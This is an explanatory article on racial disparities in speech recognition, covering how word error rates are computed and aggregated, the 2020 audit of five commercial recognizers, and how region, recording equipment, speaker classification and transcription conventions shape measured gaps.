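# Racial Disparities in Speech Recognition: How Word Error Rate Gaps Are Measured, Explained and Compared

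## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. People use it for captions, dictation, medical notes and voice assistants, but it works better for some of them than for others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers, nearly twice the 0.19 for white speakers. Recognizers have improved a good deal since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models in April 2026, and Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine.

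Both findings rest on the word error rate, which compares a system's output with a human transcript word by word.

### From sound to text

A recognizer first cuts the sound into short windows. Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and measures its energy in a range of frequency bands. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the average length of a word in conversation as about 250 milliseconds, so one word covers about 25 windows, and it is hard to tell exactly which windows belong to which letters.

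Speech recognition systems use two kinds of knowledge. The first is acoustic knowledge of which speech sounds a stretch of audio probably contains. The second is knowledge of which words tend to follow others. After "she poured a cup of", for example, "tea" is much more likely than "key". Current designs differ mainly in where this second kind of knowledge comes from.

Hybrid systems, the oldest of the designs still in use, keep the two apart. An acoustic model relates audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary relates sounds to words, and a separate language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is. The system then searches for the word sequence W that gives the highest value of

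P(audio | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and the dictionary supply the first factor and the language model supplies the second, so the system can choose a common phrase over a rare one that fits the sound slightly better. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested two hybrid recognizers built with Kaldi, a toolkit researchers often use for such systems. Because the parts are separate, researchers can try to find out which one fails. Koenecke and colleagues did this and traced the 2020 gap mainly to the acoustic models, although they had to use public language models in place of the companies' own.

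A second design does without the dictionary and the language model. Its name is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. A neural network called an encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, and a thin output layer picks one character, or a blank, for each time step. A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the rule with the word "dinner": without a blank between the two n's, the rule would merge them and the output would read "diner". For any one alignment of characters a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on with the audio, the model computes

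P(alignment | audio) = p(a₁ | audio) × p(a₂ | audio) × p(a₃ | audio) × …

A CTC model predicts the character at each time step independently of the characters at other time steps, so it does not learn a language model from its training transcripts. Jurafsky and Martin consider it essential to add a separate one, but bias researchers often test CTC models without it. Mojarad and Tang tested wav2vec 2.0, a well-known encoder of this type, this way, as did Ginjala and colleagues. With no language model attached, its errors reflect fairly directly what the encoder extracts from the sound.

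Whisper belongs to a third family, the encoder-decoders. Here a second network, the decoder, generates the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one:

P(text | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) × p(y₂ | y₁, audio) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, audio) × …

Whisper's decoder predicts each new token from both the audio and the text so far. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, and from them the decoder learned an implicit language model that can't be separated out and inspected. This language model helps when the audio is unclear, but it also allows a kind of failure that is much rarer in CTC models. Once the text has drifted from the audio, each wrong token becomes context for the next, which can lead to a hallucination, fluent output that corresponds to nothing the speaker said.

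In the newest design, the decoder is a large language model (LLM) that has already learned from huge amounts of text. *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a speech encoder processes the audio, a projector shortens the result and converts it into the kind of vectors the LLM takes as input, and the LLM generates the transcript. Developers often leave the LLM fixed and train only small add-on layers. In a variant that *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) compares with the projector, a first model writes out the speech sounds as symbols and the LLM turns those into ordinary spelling. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) calls one of its models "LLM-ASR" because the decoder has the same architecture as those in LLMs, so the name alone does not show whether a decoder learned from text beforehand.

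Decoders make speech recognition more accurate but slower. In the ranking in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), models with a transformer or LLM decoder had the lowest average error rates. The best CTC model ranked 34th, but CTC models were much faster as a group. They can also produce text while the speaker is still talking, which attention-based decoders cannot easily do because they need the whole stretch of audio first. Someone who depends on live captions may therefore be using a less accurate design than the top-ranked models use.

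### Counting errors in one utterance

To score a system, a researcher needs a reference transcript, which a human has made, and the system's output for the same audio. Text normalization comes first: a set of rules makes spelling, numbers and contractions uniform in both. A program then finds the smallest number of word changes that turns the reference into the output. The word error rate (WER) is

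WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Some authors write the result as a proportion and others as a percentage.

A speaker might say "they told me the best idea" (shortened from an example by Mojarad and Tang), and a recognizer might return "they sold the best idea now".

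| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | they | told | me | the | best | idea | – |
| Output | they | sold | – | the | best | idea | now |
| Error | | substitution | deletion | | | | insertion |

There are three errors and six reference words, so the WER is 3/6, or 0.50.

The alignment matters more than it may seem to. Both transcripts have six words, and someone who compared first word with first word, second with second and so on would find five mismatches, because the missing "me" shifts everything after it by one place. The standard method, minimum edit distance, avoids this by filling in a grid with the reference words down the side and the output words along the top. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that reconciles the two transcripts up to that point. Its value is the lowest of three candidates:

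- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion;
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 0 if the two words are identical and 1 if they are not.

In the example, comparing "they told" with "they sold" gives 1 error. Adding "me" on the reference side raises the count to 2. The words "the best idea" match and add no errors, and "now" brings the total to 3, which appears in the last cell of the grid.

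The minimum number of errors is always well defined, but its split into substitutions, deletions and insertions is not, as *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out. If the reference is "go home" and the output is "home now", one can count either a deletion and an insertion or two substitutions, which makes two errors either way. The WER is the same, but the results of a study that treats insertions as a sign of hallucination depend to some degree on how its software breaks such ties.

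WER can also go above 1, because N includes only the words in the reference and the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "yes" and the system returns "yes I think so", the WER is 3/1, or 3.00. In one case reported by Ginjala and colleagues, the largest Whisper model they tested transcribed a ten-word sentence beginning "boyd was not always popular" as "the 1st day of", repeated over and over. Three repeats of that phrase make twelve wrong words and a WER of 1.2, and each further repeat adds 0.4.

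Because WER counts insertions, 1 minus WER can be lower than the share of reference words transcribed correctly. In the worked example, four of the six reference words were correct, which is 0.67, but 1 minus WER is 0.50. For the sentence about Boyd, 1 minus WER is negative. The common description of WER as the fraction of words a system got wrong is accurate only when there are no insertions.

Nor does a WER mean much until one knows what kind of speech produced it. Jurafsky and Martin collect rough figures for good systems around 2023 and 2024:

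| Type of speech | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, "clean" part) | 1.4 |
| Telephone calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 5.8 |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 16.2 |
| Dinner parties with distant microphones (CHiME-6) | 25.5 |

The two collections differ in much besides the speakers' race, so the increase from 5.8 to 16.2 does not measure a racial gap. The makers of LibriSpeech, the collection in the first row, ran a recognizer on every reader and put those with lower error rates into the "clean" part. A very low score on that part therefore comes from readers whom an earlier system already handled well. The wav2vec 2.0 model in the 2026 benchmark had a WER of 1.79% on that part and 32.15% on voice commands that a more varied set of Americans had recorded on mobile devices.

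### From utterances to a figure for a group

A group's error rate has to combine many utterances, and there are two common ways to do it. With eᵢ for the errors in utterance i, Nᵢ for its reference words and n for the number of utterances, they are

pooled WER = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

averaged WER = (e₁/N₁ + e₂/N₂ + … + eₙ/Nₙ) / n

*Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) refers to pooling as micro-averaging, which gives every word the same weight, and to averaging as macro-averaging, which gives every utterance the same weight. The two methods can produce very different results. Suppose group A contributes a two-word utterance and an eighteen-word utterance, with one error in each, and group B contributes two ten-word utterances, with two errors in each.

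| | First utterance | Second utterance | Averaged WER | Pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 0.28 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Group B | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

The system serves group A worse by the averaged figure but makes twice as many errors for group B by the pooled figure. This difference comes entirely from one two-word utterance, in which a single error counts as 50%.

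Pooling errors across all utterances and averaging the WER of each utterance are both valid, but studies differ in which they use. The WERs of 0.35 and 0.19 in the 2020 audit are averages over snippets. Koenecke and colleagues limited the effect of very short utterances by using only snippets of 5 to 50 seconds with at least five words and matching the two groups on length. Ginjala and colleagues appear to have pooled, because their insertion rates for Indian-accented speech agree almost exactly with the number of insertions divided by the 5,154 reference words. Studies also define utterances differently. Mojarad and Tang adopt CORAAL's definition, a stretch of speech between two pauses, where a pause may be as short as 60 to 70 milliseconds. One of their utterances is just "They almost alike", where one wrong word gives a WER of 0.33. A pooled rate from one study and an averaged rate from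 another are therefore not directly comparable, even if both studies tested the same recognizer.

### Race, dialect and accent

Race is a social category. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, while an accent involves only pronunciation. Speech recognizers receive only sound, so a speaker's race can affect the output only through something audible in the recording, such as dialect, accent, voice, speaking style or microphone quality.

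Most of this research concerns African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Mojarad and Tang trace the dialect to the contact of enslaved Africans and their descendants with British-based dialects, African languages and, in some cases, creoles. AAE has a shared core but varies a good deal among speakers. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* that early research dealt mostly with urban, working-class Black men. Later work has found differences by region, age and gender. Linguists have shown for decades that AAE follows rules, though many people still regard it as careless or broken English.

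One example from pronunciation is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes". Speakers do this more often before a consonant than before a vowel, and more often in a word like "wind" than in one like "guessed", where the final consonant marks the past tense. Speakers of other varieties of English also do this, at different rates.

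One grammatical feature of AAE is the null copula, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "She happy". It occurs only in the present tense, and only where mainstream US English allows a contraction. For example, AAE speakers can say "She happy" where mainstream speakers can say "She's happy", but they keep the "is" in "I know who she is", which mainstream speakers can't shorten to "I know who she's".

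Many Black Americans use these features rarely or not at all, and most use them more in some situations than in others. For the 2020 recordings, Koenecke and colleagues counted AAE features in a sample of snippets and divided by the number of words, a measure called dialect density. It averaged 0.19 among Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, and 0.047 among those in Rochester, New York. The median error rate in Rochester was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento and far below Princeville's 0.38. Rochester contributed only 13 speakers, so the figures are weak evidence about the city as a whole, but they show that a single error rate for "Black speakers" can cover groups with very different error rates.

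Studies let one category of speaker stand for another, often without comment. Mojarad and Tang describe the 2020 result as a doubled error rate "for AAE speakers", although the audit had grouped people by race. Ginjala and colleagues keep ethnicity, accent and first language apart, and their data show why the distinction matters. With the largest Whisper model, people whose first language was English had a WER of 8.2%, against 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the native speakers' higher WER to the makeup of the test set. Its native speakers were disproportionately Black and Native American, so the comparison by first language was largely a comparison by ethnicity.

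## Choosing speakers and recordings that can be compared

The higher error rate for native English speakers in the 2026 benchmark is an example of confounding, in which something other than the factor under study affects the error rate and is more common in one group than in the other.

A comparison of Black and white speakers has many possible confounders. One group may be older or include more men. Its members may talk about topics that involve more unusual names, speak more casually because they feel at ease with the interviewer, or come from a region with its own accent. A fieldworker may have recorded them on an old tape machine. Any of these differences can produce a gap even if the recognizer would do equally well with both groups under equal conditions.

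Whether something counts as a confounder depends on the question. A study of how often a captioning product fails Black users in the United States should leave regional accents in, because they are part of how those users speak. Testing whether AAE itself causes errors requires speakers from the same region. A bad microphone distorts the answer to both questions, unless the group recorded with it also has worse microphones in daily life.

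Early tests controlled for only some of the differences between speakers and recordings. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used "accent tag" videos, in which people describe where they are from and read out a list of words that vary by region. The sample had 80 speakers, eight men and eight women from each of five places. The captions had the most errors for Scottish speakers and more errors for women than for men. The speakers read much the same words, but they had all filmed themselves, and with one video per person the study could not separate the effect of a speaker's voice from that of the microphone. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, added race and a second system. YouTube's captions were most accurate for white speakers, while Bing's differences by race were not statistically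 reliable. Neither system had a reliable difference between men and women, so the earlier gender result was not replicated.

### The 2020 audit step by step

Koenecke and colleagues used interviews instead of word lists. Their Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews with Black Americans, and their white speakers from Voices of California, a similar collection from Stanford. For both collections, linguists interviewed residents at length and human experts transcribed the recordings.

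1. They took 108 CORAAL interviews from Princeville, Rochester and Washington, DC, and 109 California interviews from Sacramento and Humboldt County. They kept adults with generally good audio and, in the California set, only non-Hispanic white speakers.
2. They cut out the longest continuous stretches in which only the interviewee spoke, between 5 and 50 seconds long, starting and ending at natural pauses. Some of the recognizers could not handle anything longer. This produced 4,449 snippets of Black speakers and 4,397 of white speakers.
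3. They cleaned the transcripts and dropped snippets with fewer than five words, which left 73 Black and 51 white speakers.
4. They matched the two sets on age, gender and snippet length. The final sample had 2,141 snippets from each group, with 73 Black and 42 white speakers and 19.8 hours of audio in total.
5. They ran every snippet through all five recognizers.

The matching in step 4 used propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a snippet belongs to one group rather than the other, given the characteristics the researcher wants to balance. Here it was the probability p that the speaker was Black, which Koenecke and colleagues estimated with a logistic regression of roughly this form:

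log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × log(snippet length) + terms for ten-year age bands

They then paired each snippet with the closest-scoring snippet from the other group, used no snippet twice, and rejected pairs whose scores differed by more than a very small margin. If one set had many long snippets of men in their sixties and the other had only a few, those few would all be paired and the surplus in the larger set would drop out. Over half of the snippets dropped out this way.

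Matching produces two sets of snippets with similar overall distributions of speaker age, gender and snippet length, but the two members of a pair can differ. An older woman and a younger man, for example, can have the same propensity score. In the matched sample, the average speaker age was 45, men supplied 44% of the snippets and the average snippet lasted 17 seconds. Propensity matching cannot adjust for characteristics left out of the regression, which here included region, topic, education and recording equipment.

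The researchers ran the tests in spring 2019, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. They used the online speech recognition services sold by Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. To test Apple's free recognizer, they wrote an iOS app that sent it the snippets. The companies did not disclose whether Siri or Alexa ran on the same technology, so the results may not apply to those assistants.

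| Average WER | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All five systems | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Microsoft (best overall) | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Apple (worst overall) | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Men, all five systems | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Women, all five systems | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Microsoft's recognizer was the most accurate of the five, but it made more errors for Black speakers than Apple's, the least accurate, made for white speakers. Apple's error rates may be high partly because its recognizer transcribed the audio as it played, while the others seem to have waited for the whole snippet.

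The error rate gap between Black and white speakers was also wider among men (0.20) than among women (0.13). The matching made Black and white speakers comparable, but not men and women within each group, so Koenecke and colleagues also ran regressions with race, age, gender and snippet length. These again showed a larger gender difference among Black speakers. Earlier research had found that men tend to speak more informally in conversation, with shorter pronunciations and more false starts, which would raise their error rates in both groups.

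Differences in topic affect this comparison less than one might expect. Local names such as "Tarboro" and "Yurok" were hard for the recognizers to spell, but the results barely changed when Koenecke and colleagues removed snippets containing hard city names. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers on short phrases that speakers in both groups happened to say in identical words.

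### Region and recording equipment

The main weakness of the 2020 audit is that all of its Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all of its white speakers lived in California. The sites also differed in when and how linguists recorded the interviews.

| Site | Group | Speakers | Recording | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, NC | Black | 21 | 2004, cassette | 0.38 |
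| Washington, DC | Black | 39 | 2016, digital | 0.31 |
| Rochester, NY | Black | 13 | 2016, digital | 0.20 |
| Sacramento, CA | white | 17 | 2014, digital | 0.18 |
| Humboldt County, CA | white | 25 | 2017, digital | 0.15 |

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge the problem of region but give two reasons for thinking that AAE mattered more. Error rates rose with dialect density, and the two California sites had similar error rates although one is rural and the other is the state capital. If region had a large effect, some of it should have appeared within California.

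The argument from California is weak because results from two places in one state are little guide to how well the recognizers would have transcribed white speakers in North Carolina, the appropriate comparison group for Princeville. Rochester is more informative. Its speakers were Black and lived in the East, and the recognizers did almost as well with them as with white Californians, so living in the East is not enough to produce a high error rate. But Rochester, like California, is outside the South, and its sample is small.

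*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on region. It compared CORAAL with the Nationwide Speech Project, which recorded speakers from several US dialect regions, and matched the two on age, gender and clip length. Error rates ran from 27.5% (Midland) to 34.5% (Mid-Atlantic) in the Nationwide Speech Project and from 40.1% (Rochester) to 46.3% (Princeville) in CORAAL. Rates therefore varied by six or seven percentage points across regions within each collection, but every CORAAL site had a higher error rate than any region in the Nationwide Speech Project.

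Part of that remaining difference may come from the collections themselves, which differed in recording quality and transcription practices. Chang and colleagues also tried to hold the words constant by comparing only word sequences that occurred in both collections. They were left with 250 two-word and 39 three-word sequences, which shows how little two sets of free conversations overlap.

Whether recording equipment affects the comparison is also an open question. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the Princeville cassettes but thought them unlikely to affect the main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined this with a later recognizer, Whisper, in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. On utterances cut from the CORAAL interviews, Whisper's WER was 56% for Princeville and between 25% and 27% for two communities in Georgia. They also found a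 documentary film, *This Side of The River*, in which Princeville residents give similar interviews recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's WER on 316 utterances from the film was 29%.

The drop from 56% to 29% is large, but I would not attribute all of it to the tape, and Li and colleagues are similarly cautious.

People tend to speak more carefully for a film crew than in a long conversation with a researcher, and film editors choose clear passages. Li and colleagues list speaking style among the topics that still need study.

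Their other comparisons give mixed evidence. Whisper also did poorly on interviews from the Lower East Side of Manhattan, which were recorded digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee. On whole interviews from Washington, however, the WER was only slightly higher for a taped set (22%) than for a digital one (20%). Princeville's language is also distinctive. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each site, the models from the other sites predicted Princeville's text worst. Because Princeville has both a distinctive dialect and cassette recordings, the CORAAL recordings alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

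The 2020 audit's average WER of 0.35 for Black speakers is therefore probably somewhat higher than the five recognizers would have had on good recordings of the same people. But the cassettes cannot explain the whole gap, because more than half of the Black speakers were from Washington, where the recordings were digital and the median WER was 0.31.

### Four groups from one region

The most direct way to control for region is to find all the speakers in one place. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. Their recordings came from a corpus of Pacific Northwest English, whose speakers are long-term residents of Washington State. They compared African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama (Native American) speakers. All of them read words inside the phrase "write ___ today" under the same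 recording conditions, so the design also controls for vocabulary and equipment.

| WER by group | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Scott and colleagues write that the gaps "remained consistent across systems". This is true of the ChicanX and Yakama speakers, who had higher error rates than the Caucasian American speakers on all four systems. But in the paper's table, the gap between African American and Caucasian American speakers varies from ten points with Apple and Google to two with Amazon and zero with IBM. IBM's recognizer made slightly more errors in total for the Caucasian American speakers (1,800) than for the African American speakers (1,695).

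The sample is also very small. The corpus has 68 Caucasian American speakers and only five African American ones, and the test used four people from each group. Even that number is uncertain, because a later table in the paper lists three African American and five Yakama speakers. The reported ages also conflict, since the five African Americans in the corpus are between 35 and 72, but the four in the test are between 23 and 64. With so few people, a single speaker with an unusually high or low error rate could create a gap or hide one, so IBM's equal rates are no more reliable than Apple's ten-point gap.

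The tests date from 2022, so the results also do not describe the systems on sale in 2025. Scott had already analyzed four commercial recognizers on speakers from the same four backgrounds in a master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (2023).

The average gap between African American and Caucasian American speakers was 5 points, compared with 16 in the 2020 audit. Region may not explain all of the 11-point difference, because the two tests also differed in the year, the choice of systems and, above all, the task. People speak much more carefully when reading single words in a fixed phrase than in an interview.

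Earlier work on the same region suggests that error rates depend on the speaking task. In *Uneven success*, Wassink (2021) used a Microsoft recognizer to transcribe 16 speakers holding conversations, playing word games and reading a fable. Conversation contained 70% of the errors. That share alone is weak evidence, because conversation also contained many of the words (up to 6,019 per speaker, against 342 in the fable), but the error rate was also higher in conversation than in the games or the fable for all four groups. Across all three tasks, Wassink counted 1.6 errors per 100 words for Caucasian American speakers, 3.6 for African American, 6.3 for Yakama and 6.6 for ChicanX speakers. These counts follow a coding scheme for pronunciation errors and are not WERs, but the groups are in the same order as in the later averages. A study that compared only Black and white speakers would have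 missed the two groups with the most errors.

### Interviews, read text and spoken commands

Researchers who want to compare groups usually choose among three kinds of recording.

| Recording | What is the same for all speakers | What can differ or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, matched afterward | Type of conversation, plus whatever the researcher matches on | Words and topics differ; equipment and region often do |
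| The same words or sentences, read aloud | Vocabulary and grammar | Casual speech and the speakers' own grammar are missing |
| Free answers to prompts | The task and its general topic | Words, names and sentence length differ; conversation is missing |

Having everyone read the same text makes speakers easier to compare, but it also changes what they say. Someone who says "he a pastor" in conversation will read "he's a pastor" if those are the words on the page, so the test misses any errors caused by the null copula (leaving out "is" or "are"). Many people also pronounce words more formally when they read. If a group's everyday speech differs more from mainstream US English than its reading does, a test on read text will understate the gap its members experience in practice.

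Gaps for second-language accents can also be larger in unscripted speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared mainstream US English with the accent recognized least accurately in each of several collections. Some of the latest recognizers still had gaps of about 10 percentage points on scripted sentences and about 20 on unscripted speech. These figures do not apply to Black Americans, who are mostly native English speakers.

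Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* describes a compromise tried by researchers at Georgia Tech and Stanford, who had speakers of Standard American English, AAVE, Spanglish and Chicano English read from a collection of podcasts. Podcast text is closer to conversation than encyclopedia sentences are, but the speakers are still reading someone else's words. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT (a similar encoder) and Whisper were all more accurate for Standard American English than for the minority dialects.

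*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta's Fair-Speech, the best-known set of unscripted answers. It contains about 26,500 recordings by 593 people in the United States, whom Meta paid to record voice commands on mobile devices. The commands last 7.4 seconds on average and cover seven areas, including music, messaging, calling and dictation. The speakers reported their own ethnicity, age, gender, income and first language.

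| Ethnicity | Speakers | Utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 180 | 7,807 |
| White | 124 | 5,646 |
| Native American, American Indian or Alaska Native | 105 | 4,632 |
| Asian, South Asian or Asian American | 82 | 3,854 |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 63 | 2,814 |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 22 | 969 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 749 |

These proportions are far from those of the US population. This helps in comparing groups, but it means that an overall WER on Fair-Speech does not estimate the error rate for Americans in general. The groups also differ in gender balance. Men recorded many more of the Black speakers' utterances than women did, while the reverse was true for Asian speakers. Men had higher error rates than women with every recognizer that Veliche and colleagues tested, so a simple comparison of Black and Asian speakers mixes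 the effects of ethnicity and gender. Only 41 of the 593 people earned more than $100,000 a year.

Published accounts disagree about what the speakers in Fair-Speech were asked to do. Ginjala and colleagues state that all of them "read the *same prompted sentences*", and conclude that vocabulary cannot explain any differences in WER. But Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that participants came up with their own commands in response to prompts, such as how they would search for a song, or how they would make plans with friends and decide where to meet. They chose this method over a script because people who read aloud pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce unfamiliar names.

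The makers' account is the one to follow, and it implies that Fair-Speech does not control vocabulary. Two people given the same prompt about music can name different artists, and a recognizer may transcribe one name correctly but not the other. One person may say three words and another a long sentence. If such choices differ on average between ethnic groups, they can widen or narrow the error rate gap even when pronunciation does not differ.

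This mistake does not affect the error rates that Ginjala and colleagues report, but it does affect some of their explanations. They found almost no gender gap on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, where the higher error rate was at most 1.12 times the lower. On Fair-Speech, one model's WER for men was 2.42 times its WER for women. They suggest that the identical prompts of Fair-Speech expose acoustic differences that the varied sentences of Common Voice hide. But the Fair-Speech prompts were not identical, so this explanation is unsupported. Men may have given different kinds of commands than women, and the many Black men in the sample would raise the male average in any case. Fair-Speech includes transcripts, so researchers could check whether the commands differed by comparing the words each group used.

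### Who counts as a Black speaker

Every comparison also needs a rule for sorting speakers into groups. Fair-Speech uses self-report, which measures identity. Self-report is the natural choice for testing whether a product works equally well for people who consider themselves Black, but it is a poor measure of dialect, because the category can include someone who speaks AAE all day, someone who rarely does and someone who grew up in Lagos. The seven groups in Fair-Speech add up to exactly the dataset's 593 speakers, so each speaker appears in only one group, and the published counts do not show who has more than one background.

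The 2020 audit counted speakers as Black if their interviews were in CORAAL, which documents African American language in particular communities. The white speakers came from Voices of California, which documents the speech of the state. Black speakers with many dialect features may therefore be more common in the sample than among Black Americans generally. White speakers were not selected in a similar way, so the gap could be larger than it would be in a random sample.

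Some researchers combine several criteria to classify speakers. Wassink used how people identified themselves, which community their social ties were in and how long they had been part of it. These criteria better reflect the conditions under which people acquire a dialect, but applying them takes far more work than asking a question on a form. Tatman had no self-reports of race for the YouTube speakers and chose not to guess it.

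Casual Conversations, another dataset that Veliche and colleagues list, has labels for skin tone instead of ethnicity. Skin tone is useful for testing face recognition, but it is not audible. A Black American and an Indian immigrant can have the same skin tone and very different accents, and two siblings who speak alike can fall into different skin tone categories. Grouping speakers by skin tone may therefore hide a gap that labels for ethnicity or dialect would reveal.

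Researchers can also label recordings by how they sound. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used an automatic dialect classifier to pick out AAE recordings, then measured a recognizer's errors on them. This method works on large amounts of audio even when the speakers' race is unknown. But it selects recordings that resemble what the classifier has learned to treat as AAE, so it leaves out Black speakers with few dialect features and may include speakers of other backgrounds. If the classifier finds only the most distinctive recordings, which are probably also the hardest to transcribe, the gap will look larger than it is for AAE speakers as a whole.

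## Human transcripts and text cleaning before scoring

The choices transcribers make when writing a study's reference transcripts can create a gap in word error rate between two groups or hide one.

Suppose a speaker says "I'm gonna go" and the transcriber writes "i'm gonna go", but the recognizer returns "i'm going to go". The alignment has one substitution ("going" for "gonna") and one insertion ("to"), so the WER is 2/3, although the recognizer got every word right. If the researcher first changes "gonna" to "going to" in both texts, the WER is 0. The WER also depends on which text is the reference. With "i'm going to go" as the reference and "i'm gonna go" as the output, there are still two errors but four reference words, so the WER is 2/4. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) uses "gonna" and "going to" as its example of two ways to write the same speech, a difference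 that WER counts like any other error.

Such differences distort a comparison when they are more common in one group's transcripts. If the transcribers of one collection write "gonna" and those of another write "going to", a recognizer that always outputs "going to" will look worse on the first collection, even if the speakers in both speak the same way. This was a risk for the 2020 audit because the interviews with Black speakers and those with white speakers had been transcribed by different teams.

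### Cleaning rules in the 2020 audit

Koenecke and colleagues dealt with the problem by cleaning the texts before scoring. These are the rules that matter most for dialect:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Respell "aks" as "ask" in the human transcripts | No recognizer spells the word the way some AAE speakers pronounce it |
| Change "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to" | The same words can have two spellings |
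| Remove fillers such as "um", "uh" and "mhm" | Recognizers treat them differently, and so may human transcribers |
| Remove expletives | Some recognizers leave them out |
| Delete flags that mark unintelligible speech | Recognizers usually wrote nothing for these stretches |

Removing the flags for unintelligible speech could affect the two groups differently, because the flags occurred in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the white speakers' snippets. Without a flag, the reference has no words for that stretch, and anything the recognizer outputs there counts as an insertion. Koenecke and colleagues therefore reran the analysis without the snippets that had questionable content, and the results were nearly identical. That check covered the respellings and the flags, but not the expansion of "gonna" or the removal of fillers and expletives.

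The rules also treat similar words differently. "Gonna" becomes "going to", but "imma", a common AAE form of "I'm going to", only becomes "ima". If a recognizer writes "I'm going to" for "imma", the output counts as three errors on a single reference word. This probably happened too rarely to change the averages much, but it would matter in a study of that feature.

The 2020 gap also appeared on phrases that both groups said in identical words, which is a stronger reason to think that transcription habits did not produce it. The reference texts for those phrases were the same, so neither team's spelling conventions could favor one group.

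### Verbatim and edited transcripts

Transcribers decide much more than spelling, including whether to keep fillers, repeated words and false starts. A verbatim transcript includes them, while an edited one leaves them out. Linguists and clinicians often need verbatim transcripts, but people reading captions or dictating letters usually want edited ones.

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, measured how much the choice between verbatim and edited transcripts affects WER. They compared verbatim and edited transcripts of the same audio with the same content words. Scored against each other, the two versions differed by a WER of 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on recorded meetings. Whisper's WER on the TED talks was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on which version was the reference, although it missed 3.8% of content words in both cases. On the meetings, about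 60% of Whisper's reported WER came from the difference in transcription style.

The effect was larger for meetings than for rehearsed talks because people hesitate and restart more in conversation. So if one group in a bias study speaks more casually than the other, a recognizer that leaves out hesitations and restarts will have a higher word error rate for that group against a verbatim reference, even if it recognizes both groups' words equally well. Removing "um" and "uh" solves only part of this problem, because repeated words and false starts remain.

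The same question applies to grammar, where it directly affects AAE. One CORAAL speaker said "he a pastor", but many recognizers are trained mostly on mainstream US English and may write "he's a pastor".

| Reference transcript | WER if the output is "he a pastor" | WER if the output is "he's a pastor" |
|---|---|---|
| As spoken: "he a pastor" | 0 | 1/3 |
| Edited: "he's a pastor" | 1/3 | 0 |

If the reference transcript has been edited into mainstream English, a recognizer that makes the same changes to African American English gets a perfect score, and one that transcribes the speaker faithfully is penalized. A study using such references would understate how often recognizers change what Black speakers say.

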